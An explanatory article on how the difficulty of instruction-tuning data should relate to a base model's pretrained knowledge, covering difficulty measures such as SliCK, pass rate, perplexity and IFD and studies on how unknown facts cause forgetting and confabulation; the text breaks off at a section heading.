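# How the difficulty of instruction-tuning data should relate to a model's pretrained capability

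## Instruction tuning and what makes its data difficult

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they run the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model has a great deal of factual knowledge and some skill at arithmetic, code and argument, but it only continues text. If a user asks it for the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Spain, because quiz questions on the web tend to follow one another.

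Instruction tuning turns this text completer into a model that responds to requests. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which here means further training on instructions paired with target answers written by people or other language models. The datasets are tiny compared with those used in pretraining. *OPT-IML* (2022), an early large instruction-tuning project, started from models pretrained on 180 billion tokens of text. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tuned a small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

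Whoever writes the target answers often knows more than the base model or reasons better, so the examples often contain answers the model could not have produced by itself. Some researchers consider this the main purpose of instruction tuning, while others think it damages the model or teaches it to make things up. Researchers still disagree about how hard the examples should be for a given base model, and much of the disagreement comes from using "hard" to mean different things.

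### The training loss

Instruction tuning works much like pretraining. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) even calls them the same, since both train the model to predict the next token. In practice, though, tuning starts from the pretrained parameters instead of random ones, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses, and normally computes the loss only on the answer's tokens, with the instruction serving as context. Leaving the instruction out of the loss is a convention, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes 525 models trained with other weightings of instruction and answer tokens.

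Write *x* for the instruction and *y* for the target answer, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ(*y*_t | *x*, *y*_{<t}) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the answer's token number *t*, after the instruction and all the earlier tokens of the answer. The only way to shrink the sum is to raise the probability of the target tokens. A token that already has probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. One with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9.

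*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at every position, the loss pushes the model towards giving probability 1 to the token in the dataset and 0 to every other token, as if only that token were right. The push is stronger when the model currently gives the dataset's token a lower probability. If that probability is *p*, the gradient on the token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is *p* − 1, so the push has size 0.1 for a token at 0.9 and 0.999 for a token at 0.001.

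Nothing in the formula refers to what the model learned in pretraining, which can differ from one question to the next. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put thousands of factual questions to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. When asked who founded Science of Mind, it always gave the right answer, Ernest Holmes, as its most probable one. When asked where Benedict is located, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, the answer in the dataset.

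Suppose a tuning set includes both questions. On the Holmes question, training strengthens the link between the question and information the model already had. On the Benedict question, the loss falls as "Hubbard County" becomes more probable, even though the model has no grounds for that answer. The loss penalizes probability assigned to "I don't know" just as it penalizes probability assigned to "Louisiana". Training rewards an admission of ignorance only if someone writes one into the dataset as the target answer, and even then it rewards the words whether or not they are true of the model.

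Researchers dispute whether a model trained on many Benedicts will guess more about everything else. The answer depends on how models generalise and doesn't follow from the formula.

### Five senses of difficulty

Xie and colleagues note that a model may assign low probability to a target answer because the target is questionable, for instance one good wording among many, or because the model lacks knowledge that tuning is supposed to supply. Someone building a dataset should distinguish these cases, even though the loss treats them alike. Finer distinctions can also be drawn, because "difficult" has at least five meanings in discussions of instruction data.

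The Benedict question is difficult because it depends on a fact the base model has not learned. An example is *unknown* if the base model never produces the answer, however many times we sample from it, and *known* if it sometimes does. The Benedict question is otherwise trivial, since its answer is two words long and requires no reasoning beyond recalling the fact.

The length and detail of a target answer are separate from whether the model knows its content. The answer to an instruction such as "Tell me about Marie Curie" can be two sentences, or six hundred words with dates, collaborators and the wording of prize citations. The longer answer makes more claims, so it is more likely to include something the model does not know, but a strong base model may know all of them.

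Instructions can also be hard because the response must meet many requirements at once. For example, "Describe Paris in exactly three sentences, name one river and one museum, avoid the word 'city', and end with a question" requires only a short answer and facts that a base model would already have learned.

An answer can also be difficult simply because the model would not have written it that way. Any recent base model can explain why the sky is blue, but a target answer from a physicist who writes in clipped notes full of private abbreviations would still be difficult because of its wording. The usual measure of this difficulty is perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is under the model and is low when the text is close to what the model would write itself. An odd style and an unknown fact both produce improbable tokens, so perplexity can't be used to distinguish them.

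The last sense of difficulty is the number of reasoning steps, which is the main sense used in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). For part of their work, they used a generator of school-style arithmetic problems, each a network of interdependent quantities, and set the difficulty by the number of operations, from 2 to 20 in their tests. A problem with 14 operations can be hard for a model even though every number it needs is in the problem.

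The difficulty of real mathematics data can't be set directly, so Liu and colleagues measured it by the length of the chain of thought, the written intermediate reasoning before an answer. Their training solutions ran from under 1,000 tokens to 20,000. This is a sensible proxy, and they checked that a much larger model solved the problems with longer solutions less often. But it doesn't separate two of the five senses of difficulty, because every example with many steps also has a long answer.

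The senses of difficulty are easiest to distinguish when only one thing changes. Suppose the 14-operation problem has two correct solutions, one that the model produced on a lucky attempt and one by a mathematician who skips the obvious lines. The number of operations is the same, but the mathematician's solution will probably be much further from the model's own writing, and it may be shorter too. Whether it is the "harder" training example depends on which sense of difficulty is meant.

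How difficult an example is depends on the model. A model that saw enough Minnesota geography in pretraining already knows about Hubbard County, and 14 operations that defeat one model may be routine for another. Liu and colleagues found that a stronger base model gained from a wider range of difficulty than a weaker one did. The quantity of interest is therefore *relative difficulty*, which is how hard an example is for the model about to train on it, and a label such as "graduate level" is a poor measure of this.

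### Confabulation and factual forgetting

The most common worry about difficult data is that it causes "hallucination". Researchers use that word for two different failures, and measuring one may reveal little about the other.

Confabulation is a confident false answer from a model that lacks the knowledge or skill to give a true one. For example, a model confabulates if it never learned where Benedict is but confidently answers "Louisiana". Factual forgetting is when a model answers a question correctly before tuning but wrongly afterwards. In an example from Kaplan and colleagues, teaching a model during tuning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece damaged its knowledge of real cities, and it began to make mistakes about places such as Milan.

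Kaplan and colleagues explicitly define "hallucination" as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before tuning, and they separate this from errors caused by gaps in pretraining. Their held-out test questions cover only facts that the base model got right every time. The test therefore measures forgetting cleanly, but it cannot show whether the model tends to guess about things it never knew.

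The earlier experiment by Gekhman and colleagues is less clear-cut. It uses closed-book question answering, in which the model has no documents to consult, and it uses accuracy on new questions as a proxy for hallucination. An answer scores only if it matches the reference exactly, so a false answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A fall in accuracy shows that the tuned model makes worse use of what it knew, which is how Gekhman and colleagues mostly describe it, but not that the model has become more likely to make up answers.

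The difference affects which remedies work. One remedy for forgetting is to keep the model's outputs during tuning close to those of an earlier copy. This can preserve correct answers about Milan, but if the earlier copy already produced a guess about Benedict, it will preserve that guess too.

The closest thing to a running public count of confabulation is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, answers 20 wrongly and declines the other 20 has a rate of 50%. If it instead gets 90 right and answers the other 10 wrongly, its rate is 100%, even though it gives half as many false answers. The rate describes what a model does when it doesn't have the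 answer, but doesn't measure how often that happens.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one other model had better factual accuracy. These figures do not show how much of the gap comes from instruction data, because the models also differ in their pretraining and in the training that follows instruction tuning, and the measure counts a wrong answer the same whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and later lost it.

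### Three rival recommendations

Liu and colleagues describe three views on how hard instruction-tuning data should be, then test the question themselves. The first is that harder data teach more, because a model gains little from examples it can already handle. The second is that the data should stay close to what the base model would produce, because large departures harm its ability to generalise. The third is that intermediate difficulty works best.

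The evidence does not divide neatly among these positions. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Marion and colleagues in support of both the "harder" view and the "intermediate" one, and that study pruned pretraining data rather than instruction data. What counts as "intermediate" also depends on the dataset's range of difficulty, so the middle third of a collection of olympiad problems may be harder than the hardest third of the problems in a school textbook. When Liu and colleagues split several datasets into thirds by difficulty and trained the same small mathematics model on each third, the middle third gave the best results for one mathematics dataset and the easiest third for another.

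The first two camps are often addressing different choices, one about which problems to include and the other about which answers. LIMO and s1, two reasoning datasets from 2025 that Liu and colleagues place in the "harder" camp, exclude problems that the base model already solves. Some of the work on staying close to the base model starts from a fixed instruction with several candidate answers and picks the one most like the model's own output. A dataset can do both by pairing hard problems with solutions in a style familiar to the model. The two approaches conflict on problems that the model never solves, because someone else has to write the correct solution.

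## Measuring what a model already knows and can do

Relative difficulty depends on the model, so a dataset builder has to measure the model before training it. Asking a base model what it can do is unreliable because it only continues text. Researchers therefore either have the model produce many answers and check them, or compute the probability it assigns to an answer someone else wrote. The first method takes far more work, and the two often measure different things.

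### Sampling answers to factual questions

For their 2024 experiment on PaLM 2-S, Gekhman and colleagues built a procedure called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). It sorts question-and-answer pairs by how reliably the base model produces the answer:

1. Write a prompt with four solved questions of the same kind, followed by the test question. For "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?", the prompt first gives the occupations of four other people, and the model continues the pattern with an occupation.
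2. Record the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always takes the most probable next token (a "temperature" of 0).
3. Sample 16 more answers at temperature 0.5, a setting that sometimes lets less probable tokens through.
4. Repeat with nine other random sets of four solved questions, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers.
5. Compute the fraction of correct answers, separately for the greedy and the sampled ones. An answer is correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

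Gekhman and colleagues call this fraction P_Correct and use it to define four categories.

| Category | Greedy answers (temperature 0) | Sampled answers (temperature above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct = 1 | any value |
| MaybeKnown | P_Correct between 0 and 1 | any value |
| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct = 0 | P_Correct above 0 |
| Unknown | P_Correct = 0 | P_Correct = 0 |

One question in their data was "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The answer is Punta Gorda, but some of PaLM 2-S's greedy answers were Belmopan, the capital of Belize, where the district lies. Suppose, with invented counts, that 3 of the 10 greedy answers and 40 of the 160 sampled ones were Punta Gorda. P_Correct would be 0.3 for the greedy answers and 0.25 for the sampled ones, and the question-answer pair would be MaybeKnown. The sampled answers affect the category only when every greedy answer is wrong.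 If all 10 greedy answers had been Belmopan, a single correct sample would make the pair WeaklyKnown, and it would be Unknown only if all 160 samples were wrong too.

A single answer can therefore determine whether a pair counts as known or unknown, and the result can be wrong either way. If a model has a 1% chance of producing the right answer on each sample, it will miss 160 times in a row about 20% of the time. A model can also be right by luck, especially where there are few plausible answers. Of the 81,700 training questions, 34% were Unknown, but this varied from 53% for "Where was X born?" to only 5% for "Which country is X located in?" Guessing probably explains some of that gap.

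Still, the labels predicted behaviour well. No matter how Gekhman and colleagues tuned the model, it never answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. They also tried P(True), a method that takes less compute. It shows the model the reference answer and measures the probability the model gives to "True". In a preliminary comparison where both methods labelled the same share of questions Unknown, the tuned model correctly answered more of the questions P(True) had labelled Unknown than of those the original method had.

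The main drawback of SliCK is the number of model runs it requires, which was more than 15 million for the full dataset. It also works only for short answers, because long ones would require deciding what counts as a match, a problem Gekhman and colleagues left to future work.

### Pass rate and solution length

The equivalent measure for skills is the pass rate. Have the model attempt a problem *n* times, count the *c* correct attempts, and divide:

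$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{c}{n}$$

A related measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass rate and pass@k can give very different impressions of what a model can do. A model that solves a problem in 2 of 32 attempts has a pass rate of 6%, but its pass@8, the chance that at least one of 8 attempts succeeds, is 44%. Whether the problem is "beyond" the model therefore depends on how many attempts you allow. Even a model that fails all 32 attempts could have a true pass rate of up to about 9%.

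Measuring pass rates on reasoning problems takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate a full solution for every attempt. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, 32 attempts at one problem take 320,000 tokens. The method also requires answers that a program or another model can check, and checking only the final answer gives full credit to correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

The length of the reference chain of thought is easy to measure by counting tokens. Liu and colleagues compared it with pass rates from 32 attempts per problem by Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which could also write and run code. The models they then trained had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and had not been instruction-tuned. Their result therefore shows that problems with longer solutions tend to be harder for a strong model, but it is weak evidence of which problems the 1.5-billion-parameter model could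 solve.

Solution length alone can't measure how difficult an example is for a particular model, because the length is the same for every model. It also depends on who wrote the solution. A writer who checks every step twice might double the measured difficulty of the same problem.

### Perplexity and instruction-following difficulty

Perplexity applies to any written answer, whether or not anyone can check it. It is the training loss from the previous section, averaged over the *T* tokens of the answer and put through an exponential:

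$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The model only has to process the text once and doesn't generate anything, so perplexity is much cheaper than sampling.

Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can hide an unknown fact in a long answer. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to every token except one, a surprising name with a probability of 0.01. In a four-token answer, that name raises the perplexity from 1.1 to 3.4. In a 40-token answer, the perplexity rises only to 1.24. A long biography could contain an unknown fact in every paragraph and still have a lower perplexity than a short poem.

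A high loss may also come from the answer's own text and have little to do with the instruction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to correct for this with a score they called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD. Write ℓ(*y* | *x*) for the average loss per token when the model sees the instruction, and ℓ(*y*) for the average loss when it sees only the answer. Then

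$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\ell(y \mid x)}{\ell(y)}$$

A low score means the instruction makes the answer much easier to predict. A score near 1 means the instruction hardly helps, which Li and colleagues interpret as difficulty. A score above 1 means the instruction makes the answer harder to predict. They take this as a sign that the instruction and answer do not belong together, and discard the example.

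The same group later changed the formula. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, divide the perplexities instead of the losses:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)} = e^{\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y)}$$

The new formula can change which examples look difficult. An answer with a loss of 1.0 with the instruction and 2.0 without it scores 0.5 under the original formula, and so does an answer with losses of 0.2 and 0.4. Under the new formula, they score 0.37 and 0.82. The two formulas agree only on whether a score is above or below 1, so other thresholds don't carry over between papers that use different formulas.

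Either version takes two passes over each example. The original method also needed a short training run on about 1,000 examples before scoring, so its scores describe a slightly tuned model rather than the base model. *Superfiltering* dropped this step.

IFD can be high even when a task is easy. For example, if an instruction asks for the opening of a famous speech, the model can predict most of the answer from the answer's first few words. The instruction then adds little, so the score may be close to 1.

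Another option is to watch the model learn. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, measured how much of an example's total fall in perplexity happens during the first pass through the training data:

$$\text{LP}(1) = \frac{P_0 - P_1}{P_0 - P_n}$$

Here *P*₀ is the perplexity before training, *P*₁ the perplexity after the first pass, and *P*ₙ the perplexity at the end. A low value means that the model learned the example late, which the method treats as a sign of difficulty. Scoring the data this way requires a complete training run. Another version divides by *P*₀ alone and needs only one pass, but its ranking agreed only moderately with the full version's.

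### How far the measures agree

Much of the evidence on agreement compares the same measure across different models. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues ranked the examples in three instruction datasets by IFD, using LLaMA2-7B and several much smaller models. The rank correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that examples with a high IFD are probably difficult for any model, and that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can score the data about 20 times faster.

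Despite these correlations, models agree less about which examples are hardest. When GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B each picked the top 5% of the Alpaca dataset, only 28% of their selections matched. Mekala and colleagues found a similar pattern with their learning measure. A model with 350 million parameters and one with 13 billion ordered roughly three-quarters of all pairs of examples the same way, but their selections overlapped less as they selected less data. A small model can roughly sort examples into easy and hard for a larger model, but it is poor at identifying those at the limit of the larger model's ability.

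A difficulty score agrees even less with an example's usefulness. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) put each candidate example into the prompt as a demonstration and measured how much it lowered the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of related questions. They ranked the candidates by this reduction and again by their own IFD. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.39 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other. The top tenths of the rankings shared only 10% and 14% of their examples, compared with about 10% for two random selections.

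Han and Huang describe the relationship as negative in their abstract, but both of their correlations are positive. Their results support the weaker claim that the examples a model finds hardest are no more likely than others to be its best demonstrations. A good demonstration is also not necessarily good training data, and selecting training data by IFD has sometimes worked, as a later section discusses.

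### Facts that sampling does not find

Several studies since 2025 show that a model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it, so a fact labeled Unknown may still be stored in the model.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small instruction-tuned models. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For each question, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a score ranked the correct answer higher. The classifier did better than any score based on the model's output probabilities, by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the true answer in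 1,000 attempts. SliCK, which uses 170 attempts, would probably label such facts Unknown.

Models can produce some of these facts under other conditions, which partly answers the objection that recognising an answer is a weak form of knowledge because it is easier than producing one. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models that can answer either directly or after written reasoning. They asked mostly simple questions that need no working out, and took up to 100 samples. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset, and in one case nearly doubled it. Part of the gain came from extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one benchmark still rose from 21% to 26%. Most of the rest came from the model recalling related facts before answering.

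Prompt wording also affects the results. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not reason their best on factual questions by default, and that explicitly asking them to think step by step can help even when this is unnecessary for mathematics or code.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated how often models store facts that they fail to recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as *known* only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of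 the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Even so, the distinction seems real. In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

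Larger models encode more of the facts. Of the four Gemma 3 models tested, the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23%. Unknown therefore usually means that the fact is missing from a small model, but for a frontier model it more often means that the fact is hard to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues estimate that fully testing one frontier model costs about $500, so builders can check which is true of their model.

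Despite these results, SliCK is useful when the target answers are short and direct, because its labels describe what a model can produce directly. If the target answers include written reasoning, it would make more sense to let the model reason during the test as well.

### Wrong references and noisy losses

Every measure so far also depends on a correct reference answer. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that exact matching had marked wrong, 90 were wrong and the other 10 were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail.

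That check does not cover ambiguous questions. "Where is Benedict located?", the Unknown example from the previous section, has Hubbard County as its reference answer, but there are also Benedicts in Nebraska and Maryland. A model that knew about all three could answer "Nebraska" every time and still have the question labelled Unknown. To avoid this, Calderon and colleagues used web searches to remove questions with more than one possible answer, and dropped a fact if any of its questions failed. Builders can also recheck the reference answer if a model gives the same "wrong" answer 170 times.

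A mistaken reference also raises perplexity, and so does a question with many good answers. *D3* (2025), a method for selecting instruction data, tries to remove the effect of many good answers. For each token, it combines the loss *L* with the entropy *H*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens:

$$\text{UPD}_t = \sigma(L_t) \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{H_t}{(\log V)^{\beta}},\ 0\right)$$

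Here σ rescales the loss to between 0 and 1, *V* is the vocabulary size, and β is an adjustable constant. A token scores high only if the model assigned high probability to a different token. The score drops if the model spread probability over many tokens, on the assumption that the reference is one of many good wordings.

This is sensible when the model is uncertain about wording, but risky when it is uncertain about facts. A model that hasn't learned where Benedict is will also spread its probability widely, and the formula would discount that missing knowledge as if it were a matter of style. *D3* handles factual errors in the data separately by having a stronger model judge each example, which works only to the extent that the stronger model has learned the relevant facts.

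### Matching the measure to the kind of difficulty

None of these measures covers all five senses of difficulty.

| Sense of difficulty | Most suitable measure | Cost per example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | SliCK | 170 short answers | Counts facts that are hard to recall as unknown |
| Length and detail | Token count, plus SliCK on individual claims | Almost nothing for the count, 170 short answers per claim | Someone has to turn the answer into separate questions |
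| Many requirements at once | Pass rate, with a check for each requirement | Many full answers | Some requirements are hard to check automatically |
| Unfamiliar wording | Perplexity, compared across answers with the same content | One pass over the text | Unknown facts raise it too |
| Number of reasoning steps | The model's own pass rate, or solution length for a rough sort | Many full solutions, or almost nothing | Lucky answers, or wordy solutions |

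The table omits instruction-following difficulty because, despite the name, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can follow the instruction. A model may rarely manage on its own to follow the earlier instruction to describe Paris in exactly three sentences without the word "city". Yet the instruction could still make a finished answer much easier to predict, which would give the example a low score. The measure is more useful for finding instructions and answers that don't match.

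## What happens when answers contain facts the model does not know

By 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and several others had suggested that tuning a model on facts it does not know would teach it to make things up. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues built SliCK, a method for identifying which facts a model lacks. Their 2024 experiment on PaLM 2-S partly confirmed the suspicion, but the harm depended heavily on how long they trained the model. They also found that the facts the model knew best did not make the best training data.

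### Varying the share of unknown facts

Every training set in the experiment had 6,142 question-answer pairs of 12 kinds, such as "Where was X born?" and "Who is X married to?" Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown pairs from 0% to 100% and kept the mix of kinds the same. They also removed training pairs that overlapped with the test set, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

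They trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and compared it at two points. Early stopping keeps the version that scores best on a separate set of questions, here usually the one after 5 to 10 epochs. At convergence, after all 50 epochs, the model answered every training question correctly, including the Unknown ones.

A larger share of Unknown examples lowered test accuracy both with early stopping and at convergence, but the drop was much greater at convergence. A model tuned only on Unknown examples answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly with early stopping and 25.8% at convergence. A model tuned on the natural mix of facts, about a third of them Unknown, scored 43.5% and 41.8%. These scores are low partly because a third of the test questions were also Unknown.

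Since the dataset size was fixed, adding Unknown examples meant removing Known ones, and the missing Known examples could have caused the drop. To check, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each dataset and trained on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference, so the Unknown examples had neither helped nor hurt. At convergence, the models trained on the full datasets did worse than those trained on the Known examples alone, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Long training on Known examples alone did almost no damage.

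The timing makes sense because the model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. At the early-stopping point, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, so the Unknown examples had not yet changed it much.

### The linear model

Gekhman and colleagues summarized this pattern with a regression on the results from every epoch and every dataset:

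$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here *K* is the number of Known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the whole dataset, and *U* is the same for Unknown examples. Accuracy is in percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy.

If half of a dataset is Unknown and the model has learned all of the Known half but none of the Unknown half, then *K* = 0.5, *U* = 0, and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.55%. If training continues until the model has learned the Unknown half too, *U* rises to 0.5. This lowers the predicted accuracy by 4.15 points, slightly more than the 3.65 points gained from the Known half, to 36.4%.

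The actual scores for the half-Unknown dataset were 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. The formula's predictions are more than two points too low in both cases, but they match the size of the drop almost exactly.

A regression like this can't prove that learning Unknown facts causes the fall, because *U* rises as training goes on and long training might itself be harmful. The deletion test is better evidence, since equally long training did little harm once the Unknown examples were removed.

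Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues held out seven of these, including "Who founded X?" and "Who is the author of X?" The coefficients for these questions were 3.2 for *K* and −3.0 for *U*, so learning the Unknown half of a dataset would lower accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 4.15 for the kinds of question in the training data. Tuning a model on the locations of obscure places can therefore make it worse at naming the founders of companies.

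### Which answers the model lost

Most of the accuracy loss was on facts the base model knew well. When the model trained only on Unknown examples, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% with early stopping to 55.8% at convergence. HighlyKnown questions made up 24% of the test set, so this fall accounts for about 9.4 of the 11.7 points lost overall. MaybeKnown questions account for another 4.2 points, and small gains on the remaining questions offset part of the loss.

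This is factual forgetting, although the experiment doesn't show whether the facts were lost from the model's parameters or only became harder to produce. Kaplan and colleagues later found a similar drop of about 15 points on facts their model had known, and no drop when they left the unknown facts out of training.

A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show more confabulation. The model tuned on the half-Unknown dataset never replied "I don't know" to a test question, at early stopping or at convergence, so it was already guessing whenever it lacked the answer, which left little room for more confabulation. The experiment can't show whether training on unknown facts would make a model that sometimes says "I don't know" say it less often.

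### Why the best-known facts were not the best training data

If unknown facts are harmful, one option is to train only on facts the model knows perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by building equal-sized datasets, one from each SliCK category.

| Training data | Accuracy, early stopping | Accuracy, convergence | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | MaybeKnown questions, early stopping |
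|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 60.1% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 52.9% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 67.6% |

With early stopping, a model fine-tuned on MaybeKnown facts, which the base model gets right only with some prompts, scored 3.1 points higher than one fine-tuned on HighlyKnown facts. About 2.5 of those points came from the MaybeKnown test questions. The two models scored almost the same on the HighlyKnown questions.

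The training loss may explain why. A HighlyKnown answer is probably so likely already that training on it changes little beyond the format. With a MaybeKnown answer, the model still gives a wrong answer substantial probability, as it did with Belmopan when the right answer was Punta Gorda, and training raises the probability of an answer the model already has some grounds for. The test questions were about other facts, so the model must have learned something that carries over, perhaps how to favour the right answer when its memory of a fact is shaky. Gekhman and colleagues don't establish the mechanism, but they conclude that MaybeKnown examples are essential if the model is to handle such questions well, and that tuning teaches more than style and format.

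This is evidence against choosing the easiest data, but it supports only a small step up in difficulty. WeaklyKnown facts, which the model gets right only in some random samples, did worse than HighlyKnown ones and caused further damage with long training. With early stopping, the natural mix did as well as pure MaybeKnown data, so a builder may only need to make sure the data includes some MaybeKnown facts.

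### Training on a model's own wrong answers

In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) reached a more surprising result with much shorter training. They gave base models multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and collected the questions each model got wrong. One dataset paired these questions with the correct answers, and another paired them with the model's own wrong answers. They tuned Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2 for three epochs, with general instruction data making up half of each training set.

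The models trained on their own wrong answers did better than those trained on correct answers they did not know. Their average lead was 5.3 points on new questions from the same source, 9.8 on other questions in the same field and 7.0 on questions from other fields. Models trained on questions they had already answered correctly did better still, beating those trained on unknown correct answers by 11 to 15 points.

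This result may have another explanation. In the dataset of unknown correct answers, the right option is never the one the base model preferred, so a model can reduce its loss by learning to avoid its own first choice. That would lower its scores everywhere, even if the new facts themselves had no effect. The same strategy would not work on a free-form question like the one about Benedict, because ruling out Louisiana leaves thousands of possible places.

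Ren and colleagues also tried putting the missing fact into the question, so that the model could read it rather than learn it. Average accuracy across the three models tested rose from 35.6% to 42.8%. This fits the idea that learning new facts harms the model, but also the other explanation, because a model that can read the fact will usually choose the correct option.

Training only on the model's own beliefs wasn't ideal either. When Ren and colleagues mixed the two datasets in different proportions, the best results usually came from some mixture of unknown correct answers and the model's own wrong ones, and the best proportion varied by model and field. They argue that tuning works best when it leaves the model's existing knowledge undisturbed. For Mistral-7B, accuracy after tuning correlated strongly, at about 0.8, with how closely the tuned model's ranking of the answer options matched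 the base model's, but for Llama-2-7B the correlation was only about 0.2 and not statistically significant.

### When the damage begins

The PaLM 2-S results suggest that unknown facts do little harm until the model learns them. A later study with a much smaller model found the opposite order, with the harm coming before the learning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings, on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, an employer and a university. Because the biographies were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly which facts the model had seen.

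They then tuned the model on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing the original biographies back into the training data helped the model recover later, but didn't prevent the initial fall. Tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage, so further training was not harmful in itself.

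The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Zucchet and colleagues mainly tracked the loss on the tokens that state each attribute, which rises as soon as the model becomes less sure of a correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues counted correct answers, and a model can lose a lot of confidence before its top answer changes. The small model was also learning only about new people, while nearly every PaLM 2-S dataset included at least some Known examples.

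Zucchet and colleagues also found that confabulation began before any tuning. As soon as the model started to learn facts about the people in its pretraining data, it began making overconfident predictions about people it had never seen. If larger models behave the same way, they already tend to guess before instruction tuning begins.

### Which other knowledge suffers

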